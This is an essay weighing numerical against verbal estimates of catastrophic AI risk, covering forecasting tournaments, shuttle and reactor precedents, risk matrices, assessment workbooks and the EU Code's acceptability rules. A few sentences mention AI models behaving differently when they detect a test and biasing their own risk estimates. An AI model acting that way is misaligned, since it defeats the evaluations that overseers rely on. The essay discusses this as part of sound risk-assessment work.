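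Theory can support probability estimates for events nobody has seen, such as large asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable way to model technological progress and politics. They call AI risk probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have to rely on judgement instead.

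The objection is weaker for several of the risks that the EU Code covers. Ransomware has years of statistics, and an AI-assisted epidemic would involve laboratory steps whose difficulty researchers can measure. Loss of control most resembles extinction, because it has no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, and they object to governments acting on such forecasts rather than to the forecasts in principle. They argue that a state owes people a reason when it restricts their freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't good enough.

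That principle limits what a government may do with a weak estimate, but it isn't a reason to prefer words to numbers. If nobody can justify "0.01% per year", nobody can justify "very low" either. Under the EU Code, the developer has to make the case, so a shortage of evidence hinders a company that wants to release a model at least as much as a regulator that wants to stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Cheap measures can pass that test. The decision on an expensive measure depends on the probability of the catastrophe, even if nobody states it. Suppose a safeguard costs €1 billion per year and would prevent a catastrophe that costs €5 trillion. Judged by expected loss, the safeguard pays for itself if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.02% per year. An official who rejects it as "too speculative" has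 either implicitly put the chance below that or decided on other grounds, which the official should explain.

### Experts and superforecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is how widely the guesses differ. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in particular dangers and superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions. Among other things, they estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

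| Position within the group | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Upper quartile | 12% | 1% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Lower quartile | 0.25% | Close to zero |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight. The experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although everyone had an incentive to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

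The 3% figure is therefore better as a record of what a group of experts believed in 2022 than as a measure of the danger. But giving numbers did reveal the disagreement between the two groups. A report in words could have hidden it, because both medians count as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

### Track records and rare events

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities also make forecasters accountable, because other people can track who gets things right. Such tracking works only when results arrive in time, and the tournament's first results were disappointing in this respect.

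The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. People who gave higher estimates of long-run risk were not clearly more or less accurate on these questions, so the results give no reason to prefer an estimate of 3% to one of 0.38%. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Its good score is not a reason to rely on it for catastrophes without precedent, because it would miss every one of them.

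Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record wouldn't help us judge a forecaster's estimates of tiny probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one could be expected to win on the Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily, each would need about a hundred million. On this argument, we can't tell from a good record on elections and wars whether someone exaggerates one-in-a-million dangers.

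These numbers are so large partly because only 1% of the imagined events are rare. A test made up entirely of rare events could be much smaller. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events should expect about 10 of them to happen. If none do, the estimates were almost certainly too high, because accurate estimates would produce that result only about once in 23,000 tests. Such a test could expose gross overestimates, but it couldn't distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance. It also couldn't show that skill at judging rare floods or coups carries over to AI, so it wouldn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection on that point.

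### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have a longer record on AI's abilities than on its harms, and they have mostly underestimated AI progress. The tournament asked about three AI benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. For gold-medal performance, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%.

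Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

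Some forecasts were much more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber study, for which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

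The misses share a cause, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than as many independent errors would be. Todd attributes many of his own to the faster pace of AI progress since 2024, and anyone who failed to anticipate that would have been wrong on many benchmarks at once. Still, if a model's danger grows with its abilities, forecasts that underestimate those abilities make risk estimates too low. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect risk estimates to be too high. They argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that logarithmic scoring encourages unsure forecasters to guess high, since the penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens is infinite.

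### Biological risk and a laboratory trial

Experts on biological weapons made both kinds of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists in a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

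A forecaster who put the overall chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and the chance with the capability at 1.5% can have thought the capability itself at most 20% likely. Unlike a rating of "low", the study's conditional estimate let readers see which assumption had failed and which number to use instead.

But the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% was also a guess. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later tested part of the reasoning behind it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which studied whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models. The participants had eight weeks to complete three tasks that matter for reconstructing a virus, such as keeping human cells alive over several generations.

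Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
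| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups of forecasters were too small to be sure of that ranking. The trial had only five successes in one group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its result is also weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

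People underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. These errors affect a risk estimate in opposite directions, so an analyst can't correct for both by moving every forecast in the same direction.

The 77 forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Experts in the earlier study had also given 0.3% as their baseline, but had said 1.5% under a condition that o3 had met by the time the 77 forecasters answered. The panels were different, so the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the comparison is a reason to be wary of such conditional estimates.

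Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and each other's predictions. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the answers were much closer together. The forecasters also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median for that case was higher, at 0.7%. These forecasts illustrate the argument, made by supporters of numerical estimates, that people can score and revise them. If a developer had rated the risk "low" both before and after the trial, readers could not have told whether the evidence had changed the developer's assessment.

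### Shuttle flights and reactor-years

Engineers have had time to compare some of their estimates with accidents. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes enormous disagreement about the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers went as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

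The shuttles flew 135 missions before NASA retired them in 2011, and two ended in disaster, a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were right.

The managers gave a number and were still wrong by a factor of about 1,500, and a developer that assesses its own AI model has similar reasons to want a low figure. But because both groups gave numbers, Feynman, an outsider, could see that they disagreed, work out what each figure implied and ask for the reasons. He would have had much less to question if both had written "very low".

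The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly that long. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, melted the cores of five reactors. The observed rate is about one accident in 7,000 reactor-years, or one melted core in 4,000. By this count the study's estimate was too low by a factor of three to five, and including partial melting in early reactors would widen the gap.

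This comparison is rough. The study analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Three accidents are also too few to establish the true rate, since there would be an 8% chance of three or more even if the study's figure were right for every reactor. Still, the study preceded all three accidents, and its estimate was far closer than that of NASA's managers. Failure records helped, and AI developers lack such records for most steps in their scenarios.

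### Unlisted scenarios

A calculation leaves out whatever its author didn't think of or didn't have time to model. SaferAI's cyber study, for example, kept nine scenarios out of 560 possible combinations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Jackson and colleagues conclude in their September 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts that many current methods may in practice give only a lower bound on the risk.

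A lower bound can be enough to justify action. If the listed scenarios already add up to an expected loss of €10 billion per year, adding more can only raise the total. But a sum of €10 million doesn't show that the total is small, because the list may leave out scenarios. Developers usually want to show that a risk is small, and omissions matter most for that claim.

Supporters of numbers reply that a quantitative model makes its assumptions visible, including its list of scenarios. This is only a partial defence, because a report in words can also list its scenarios, as Anthropic's August report did. A systematic search will find more scenarios, but neither format lets anyone measure how much of the risk remains outside the list.

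### Dependence between steps

A calculation can also be badly wrong, even with the right probability for each event, if it misjudges how the events depend on each other. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a 10% chance per year. If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If they always occur together, it is 10%. For a loss of €5 trillion, the expected loss is €5 billion per year in the first case and €500 billion in the second, even if experts agree on the probability of each step.

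In practice the answer is often somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is highly capable. If it is, each step succeeds 73% of the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds 3% of the time. Each step still has an overall chance of 10%:

0.1 × 73% + 0.9 × 3% = 10%

But the chance that all three succeed is now 3.9%, which is 39 times the figure for independent steps:

0.1 × (73%)³ + 0.9 × (3%)³ ≈ 3.9%

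Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Touzet and colleagues also found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such links.

Fukushima shows how wrong an estimate can be when it assumes that failures are independent. If three neighbouring reactors each had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of melting down, and they failed independently, all three would melt down in the same year about once in 8 trillion years. In 2011 a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

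Better calculations can do more to answer this objection than any of the others. Analysts can ask experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, as SaferAI does. They can also repeat the calculation with weaker and stronger links between steps and publish all the results. If they know nothing about the links except that no step makes another less likely, they can report the full range from 0.1% to 10%. That range is too wide for many decisions, but it accurately reflects what they know. Rating three steps "unlikely" raises the same problem, and a reader has no rule for combining the words and no way to check how the author combined them.

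### Undue weight

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that people trust numbers too much. They argue that most probabilities come from some well-founded method, so people give a guess more credibility than it deserves when it is stated as a percentage. They don't cite an experiment that shows this, and one of their own examples suggests a different problem. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called this optimistic, which bewildered experts. Khan appears to have treated a very high number as a low one. The experts noticed only because she gave a number, and would not have been bewildered if she had said "I think the risk is low."

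There is better evidence that people who make numerical estimates are overconfident. The Lewis review found the Reactor Safety Study's error bounds far too narrow. Participants in the 2026 workshop were sceptical of adding detail to AI risk models because a complicated model with poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. A calculation with 50 guessed inputs looks more scientific than one with five but may be no more accurate. The participants saw value in combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) points out that analysts can also describe their uncertainty without using probabilities.

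Rough figures avoid false precision, but they can still mislead when someone multiplies them by an enormous loss. In one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at one in a million. With a world population of 8 billion, the first forecast implies 80 million expected deaths and the second 8,000. Only the first could justify halting AI development. If no track record can show which forecaster to believe, an expected loss based on either forecast is close to arbitrary. The replies do not answer this objection, which applies most strongly to single figures for the rarest and worst events. Publishing both forecasts would at least show a government that its decision depends on an unknown probability.

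### Validation without outcomes

Insurers can test a model of flood risk against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe risk this way, because only the catastrophes it is meant to help people prevent could show that it is accurate.

Smaller incidents could provide some evidence, but the records are poor. A database may record an attack but not the tools the attackers used. Public lists of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm it. Damage estimates also differ between sources, which makes it hard to test a risk model against past years even for ordinary cybercrime. Benchmark scores measure ability rather than risk, and some AI models may behave differently when they detect a test.

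The workshop's participants suggested several partial checks. Analysts can vary one input to see how much the result changes, and if it hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. They can also see whether different groups of experts rank the factors in the same order. Two models that give different estimates of the total damage may still both predict that one safeguard would help more than another. That is often enough to choose between safeguards, but not to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, because they only test consistency.

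Experiments on single steps provide stronger evidence. The trial with 153 novices tested one step on the path from AI to an epidemic, and the median forecast for the group with AI was about five times too high. An analyst can replace that number and keep the rest of the risk model. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption and the evidence for it, so that analysts know what to revise when a new AI model or kind of attack appears. Developers could keep such a record for a verbal rating too, but it wouldn't show how far to move the rating when an assumption fails.

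AI models could produce many more estimates at little cost. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly their accuracy falls on other types of question. Jackson and colleagues warn that when AI models estimate the danger from AI, the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the question and give a biased answer. Analysts might never notice the bias without real outcomes to compare with the estimates.

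## Can one format combine numbers with judgement?

An expert who can't defend a figure of 2% per year may still be able to defend "between 1% and 10%". Several formats are designed for such rough judgements. They allow some arithmetic that is impossible with words alone, without requiring a precision that nobody can justify for an unprecedented event.

### Tenfold bands and added ranks

The five-by-five matrix that put the invented risks A, B and C in the wrong order had no upper limit on its top loss band, and its users multiplied ranks. A matrix can fix both faults if each band spans a factor of ten, the analyst adds bands whenever a risk falls outside the grid, and the score is the sum of the two ranks.

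| Rank | Probability per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01–0.1% | €1–10 billion |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | €10–100 billion |
| 3 | 1–10% | €100 billion–1 trillion |
| 4 | 10–100% | €1–10 trillion |

Addition works here because each rank counts factors of ten, which makes it a rough logarithm:

log(p × x) = log p + log x

Adding the ranks therefore approximates multiplying the probability by the loss. A (4 + 1), B (3 + 2) and C (1 + 4) all score 5. A score of 5 always means an expected loss of between €0.1 billion and €10 billion per year. The tie doesn't help a safety team choose between the three risks, but the old matrix ranked A first even though A has the smallest expected loss.

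Two risks with the same score can still differ by nearly a factor of 100. The ranges of adjacent scores also overlap. A score of 6 covers €1–100 billion per year, so a risk of €1.1 billion with that score would rank above a risk of €9 billion with a score of 5. Such errors can approach a factor of ten. Large errors are fairly rare if risks are spread evenly over the logarithmic scales within each cell. About 1 in 12 pairs with equal scores then differ by more than a factor of ten, and about 1 in 24 pairs with adjacent scores are in the wrong order. Risks whose scores differ by two or more are always in the right order.

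Narrower bands reduce the error. If each band spans a factor of about 3.2 (so two bands span a factor of ten), A scores 8, B 9 and C 10, which is the correct order. But experts would then have to distinguish a 2% chance from a 5% chance, which they may not be able to do for an AI catastrophe.

Logarithmic ranks also make previously arbitrary calculations meaningful. Ten risks with a score of 4 add up to roughly one risk with a score of 5, whereas users of an ordinary matrix can't say how many low risks make a medium one. Users can weight the ranks to reflect a deliberate aversion to large accidents. For example, multiplying the loss rank by 1.5, which matches the slope of Farmer's limit line for reactors, gives scores of 5.5 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C.

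Shipping regulators already rate risks by adding ranks. The International Maritime Organization's severity index, reproduced in *Formal Safety Assessment of a Fishing Vessel*, counts a minor injury as 0.01 deaths, a severe injury as 0.1 and a single death as 1. With only four levels, it couldn't separate a ferry sinking from a catastrophe a thousand times as large. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommended logarithmic axes because they distinguish better between hazards that vary widely in size.

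Readers may still misunderstand the scores, because a 7 looks 40% higher than a 5 but stands for 100 times the expected loss. The UK government's 2020 National Risk Register used the Winton Centre's matrix, which has cells of increasing size, but clearer labels had helped readers more than the cell sizes in the centre's experiments. Printing the range of expected losses beside each score would therefore probably help.

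### Confidence as a separate rating

A band gives the size of a risk but not the strength of the evidence. One expert might choose "1–10%" after studying 20 years of records, while another might choose it because it seemed a safe guess.

The IPCC's climate scientists rate confidence separately from likelihood. They classify the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings, without a formula, to judge their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability, so they can have high confidence that an event is "very unlikely". Unless they say otherwise, a likelihood term implies high or very high confidence. A developer who followed this convention would usually have to state that confidence was low when giving a likelihood for an AI catastrophe.

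Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, rates the *strength of knowledge* behind each probability. He and his colleague Roger Flage proposed four tests:

- whether the assumptions are reasonable or greatly simplify reality;
- whether there is plenty of reliable data;
- whether experts agree;
- whether people understand the process well enough to predict it.

Knowledge is strong if it passes all four tests, weak if it clearly fails at least one, and medium in between. Almost any estimate of catastrophic AI risk would count as weak, so a regulator learns little from a single rating for the total. Rating each step separately is more useful. In a ransomware scenario, for example, police statistics support the number of attacks without AI, while the number of extra attackers that AI would attract is based on expert opinion. The regulator could then ask for better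 evidence on the second figure.

Anthropic's August change from "very low" to "low" can be rewritten so that the level of risk and the confidence in it change independently. This example again uses invented figures, including a 3% chance of catastrophe per year if the safety argument is flawed.

| Situation | Chance per year if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall chance per year |
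|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incidents | 0.1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| More doubt about the argument | 0.1% | 30% | 1% |
| More dangerous models | 0.75% | 10% | 1% |

The last two situations have the same overall chance, so a single figure couldn't distinguish them. A rewritten rating for the one with more doubt might read, "The risk is 0.1% per year if the safety argument holds and 3% per year if it doesn't. The chance that it doesn't hold has risen from 10% to 30% because of recent incidents." A reader can see what changed and still calculate the total.

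The two ratings can also lead to double counting. If a developer reports "1% per year, weak knowledge", a cautious regulator may raise the 1% to allow for the weak knowledge, even though the developer has already done so. The developer should state whether the probability includes its doubts about the argument.

### A risk assessment workbook for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) combine numerical bands with written reasons and a systematic search for hazards. Their procedure comes as a spreadsheet workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. They preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few in depth.

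Assessors begin with a list of features in four groups. *Capabilities* are what the AI system can do, such as planning. *Domain knowledge* is what it knows, such as biochemistry. *Affordances* are the tools, access and surroundings it works with, and *impact domains* are the areas of life it could harm. For each feature, they imagine the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from both success and failure. For example, a system that plans well could help someone attack a power grid, and one that misjudges cause and effect could make disastrous decisions at a nuclear plant.

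Next, they trace a path between the feature and the harm, working from both ends. Like SaferAI's analysts, they split the path into steps and estimate the chance of each one given the steps before it.

An assessor can use a test result, such as testers getting past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, as partial evidence for one step. The assessor must also record how relevant the test is, which assumptions the estimate depends on and how much the estimate would change if one of them were wrong.

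The assessors then choose a severity level for the outcome. These are the lower limits for deaths and damage:

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

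The damage figure for level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, because levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million. The full table also covers unemployment, environmental damage, social disruption and conflict between states. At level 1, it equates one death with at least 300 people out of work for a year or more. These equivalences are value judgements, but readers can see them and object to them. The table also lets assessors rate gradual social harms, which SaferAI's method leaves out.

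For likelihood there are nine levels, most of them tenfold bands. A lookup table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Treating euros as dollars and starting severity level 4 at $400 billion gives these results for the invented risks:

| Risk | Likelihood level | Severity level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 |

C has the largest expected loss but ranks below B and ties with A because the severity bands are so wide. A step up in either severity or likelihood usually adds one point, but each severity band starts at between 20 and about 140 times the one below, while a step in likelihood is usually a factor of ten. The lookup table therefore gives too little weight to severity. For example, it gives a 20% chance of 1,000 deaths (200 expected deaths) a risk level of 7, but a 1 in 2,000 chance of 100 million deaths (50,000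 expected deaths) only a 6.

The workbook's developers could fix this by calculating the risk level from the logarithms of the two bands. Readers can avoid the problem by using the original pair of levels, which the workbook keeps in its log.

Some of the examples meant to help assessors judge small probabilities are in the wrong bands. The likelihood table lists being dealt a straight flush in poker as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and four of a kind as rarer. The true odds are about 1 in 70,000 for a straight flush and 1 in 4,000 for four of a kind, so the two examples should swap places. Rolling a double six three times in a row has odds of about 1 in 47,000 but appears in the band for 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. These mistakes are easy to correct, but an assessor who relied on the examples would misjudge a likelihood by one or two levels.

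### The report card

The workbook summarises the results in a report card, which shows the highest risk level found for each group of features. Using the highest level rather than an average stops many minor scenarios from diluting a serious one. But the highest level doesn't rise as risks accumulate, so splitting B into 20 attack routes would lower its rating here too. The workbook also counts the scenarios in each cell of the matrix, so a careful reader could still notice all 20.

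Team members first make their estimates independently. If the estimates differ widely, members compare their reasons and may revise their figures. The workbook then uses the highest remaining estimate. If three experts still put B's chance at 0.2%, 2% and 10% per year, it would use 10%. This guards against underestimates, but it makes the risk level a cautious figure rather than a best guess. The risk level will also tend to rise with the size of the team, which makes assessments by different organisations harder to compare.

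When Wisakanto and colleagues published their paper, the workbook was an early test version and they were still planning case studies. They had revised it after comments from specialists, who praised the way it splits up scenarios and records uncertainty. Such comments suggest the procedure is sensible, but don't show that its estimates are accurate. Jackson and colleagues later described the approach as "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote that paper.

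### Dark speculation

The workbook's assessors both write the scenarios and judge how likely they are. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose giving these tasks to different people to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than what already has.

Their model is an exercise that the US government runs for terrorism insurance. It sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that never took place. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The story gives the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the contaminated area, and insurers must estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar cycle for AI:

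1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. They also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates and publishes them with the story.
5. The agency writes a new story, and the cycle starts again.

The agency could be a public body, a non-profit organisation or an insurance company. In one of the paper's AI stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

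### The mathematics of imagined catastrophes

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Each new story moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. Catastrophes of each type arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year and cause an average loss of ξ, so the expected loss per year is:

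E = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + …

An analyst who relies on history will count only a fraction π of the expected loss from imagined catastrophes, so the estimate will be too low by (1 − π) times that loss.

Suppose that A has happened before, while B and C exist only in stories. Together B and C have an expected loss of €3.5 billion per year. If π is 10%, the analyst counts €0.35 billion of this and misses €3.15 billion. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. The standard deviation, a common measure of this variation, is about €0.9 billion with A alone and about €112 billion with all three risks, nearly all of it from C.

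These results don't prove that the exercise would work, because the model assumes that the underwriters' loss estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues add random errors to the losses, but these errors cancel out and only make the estimate less precise. Real errors may all go in the same direction. If the underwriters put the expected loss from B and C at three times its true value, they would overestimate it by €7 billion, more than twice the historical analyst's error. In this example, the exercise improves the estimate only if the underwriters' figure is less than 1.9 times the true one.

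The paper calls such overestimates "hyperanxiety". A regulator swayed by an alarming story and an inflated estimate could ban or delay a technology without good reason. An analyst who had never heard the story would avoid that mistake.

### Why separate the writers from the underwriters?

Separating writers from underwriters is meant to prevent hyperanxiety. A writer has to make a catastrophe vivid and coherent, and may come to believe in it. Underwriters with no stake in the story can accept that it is possible and still give it a probability close to zero. In the model, the separation improves the estimate if underwriters correct more strongly for larger exaggerations. The paper assumes that they do and doesn't test it.

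Detailed stories also help people plan a defence, because a good one includes at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, an AI developer could report the terrorist's request to the authorities, who could then check laboratories and warn transport operators. An entry such as "chemical attack: 0.1% per year" doesn't show where anyone could intervene.

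But detail makes the probability harder to use. Suppose a radioactive bomb explodes in an American city once in 1,000 years on average, and is equally likely to do so in any of 50 cities and on any of 250 working days a year. The chance of an attack in Atlanta on one particular working day is then 1 in 12.5 million per year. That figure would be correct but would make the danger look negligible. The agency must therefore say which group of similar events each story represents, and make sure that the groups don't overlap. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail an underwriter needs.

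In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose from imagined events. The exercise is therefore a precedent for estimating damage, but not for the harder task of estimating probability.

### Limits of the cycle

Each round costs money, so the agency should continue only while the next story is worth more than it costs, although nobody can know a story's value before someone has thought of it. In the model, the gains are largest in the early rounds if other analysts gradually learn to recognise the same dangers without the exercise.

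The model also treats catastrophes as independent events, although one successful cyberattack may inspire others, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport. Carpenter and colleagues think they could adapt the mathematics to allow for this. Deciding which stories to publish is a harder problem. Published stories could help attackers, and an AI system with harmful aims might choose actions that the stories don't cover. Keeping some stories private would reduce both dangers but prevent outsiders from checking the estimates. The cycle also can't measure how many catastrophes remain unimagined, so a long list of completed stories could make the agency overconfident.

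### What neither proposal has shown

Neither paper contains a completed assessment of an AI model, so there is no evidence yet that two teams using the same procedure would reach similar results, or that either procedure finds important dangers that other methods miss. The mathematical benefit of dark speculation depends on the quality of estimates that nobody has collected. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to learn whether the process is useful is to try it.

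Neither group has shown that its method gives more accurate probabilities. Bands make an estimate easier to state, and written reasons make it easier to challenge, but a team can explain its choice of band well and still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modelling, so the EU Code's requirement for state-of-the-art methods doesn't clearly oblige a developer to use either procedure.

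## Which format do decisions about acceptable risk need?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much risk is acceptable, in formats that can be compared. An estimate of "low", for example, can't be compared with a limit of 0.1% per year. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems with statistical tests, found that no major regulatory framework has specified what "acceptable risk" means in measurable terms.

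### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code

After estimating each systemic risk under Measure 3.4, developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice must judge under Measure 4.1 whether it is acceptable. They write the criteria themselves. For each risk they define *tiers*, which must meet three conditions, according to the text of the Code that the Future of Life Institute hosts:

- They refer to what the model can do. They may also refer to the model's tendencies, to risk estimates or to other suitable measures.
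- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer may use other criteria, unless it is one of the four risks that the Code names. The developer must also justify how its criteria keep each risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. The developer may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

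A tier's definition must therefore include capabilities but need not include probability. The developer must consider its risk analysis when judging whether a risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't say how much weight to give the estimate. A developer could rate a risk "moderate" and still accept it because the model remains below the next capability tier.

The Code suggests more precise formats for estimating dates than for estimating catastrophic risk. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and the Code suggests giving a time range or probability distribution.

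### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the assessment missed some of its abilities, or attackers get around the safeguards.

A margin is easy to apply to a test score. Suppose a tier begins at 60% on some test. The developer thinks its testers may have missed 10 points of the model's ability, and that better software tools will add another 5 after release. It would treat 45% as the limit.

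A margin can also be applied to a numerical risk estimate. A developer that feared an error as large as the Reactor Safety Study's, up to a factor of five, could stay within a limit of 0.1% per year by accepting only estimates below 0.02%. With a probability distribution, it could instead require 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit. The invented cyberattack simulation would pass a limit of €300 million per year if judged on its average of €213 million, but it would fail the 95% requirement because it has an 18% chance of exceeding €300 million.

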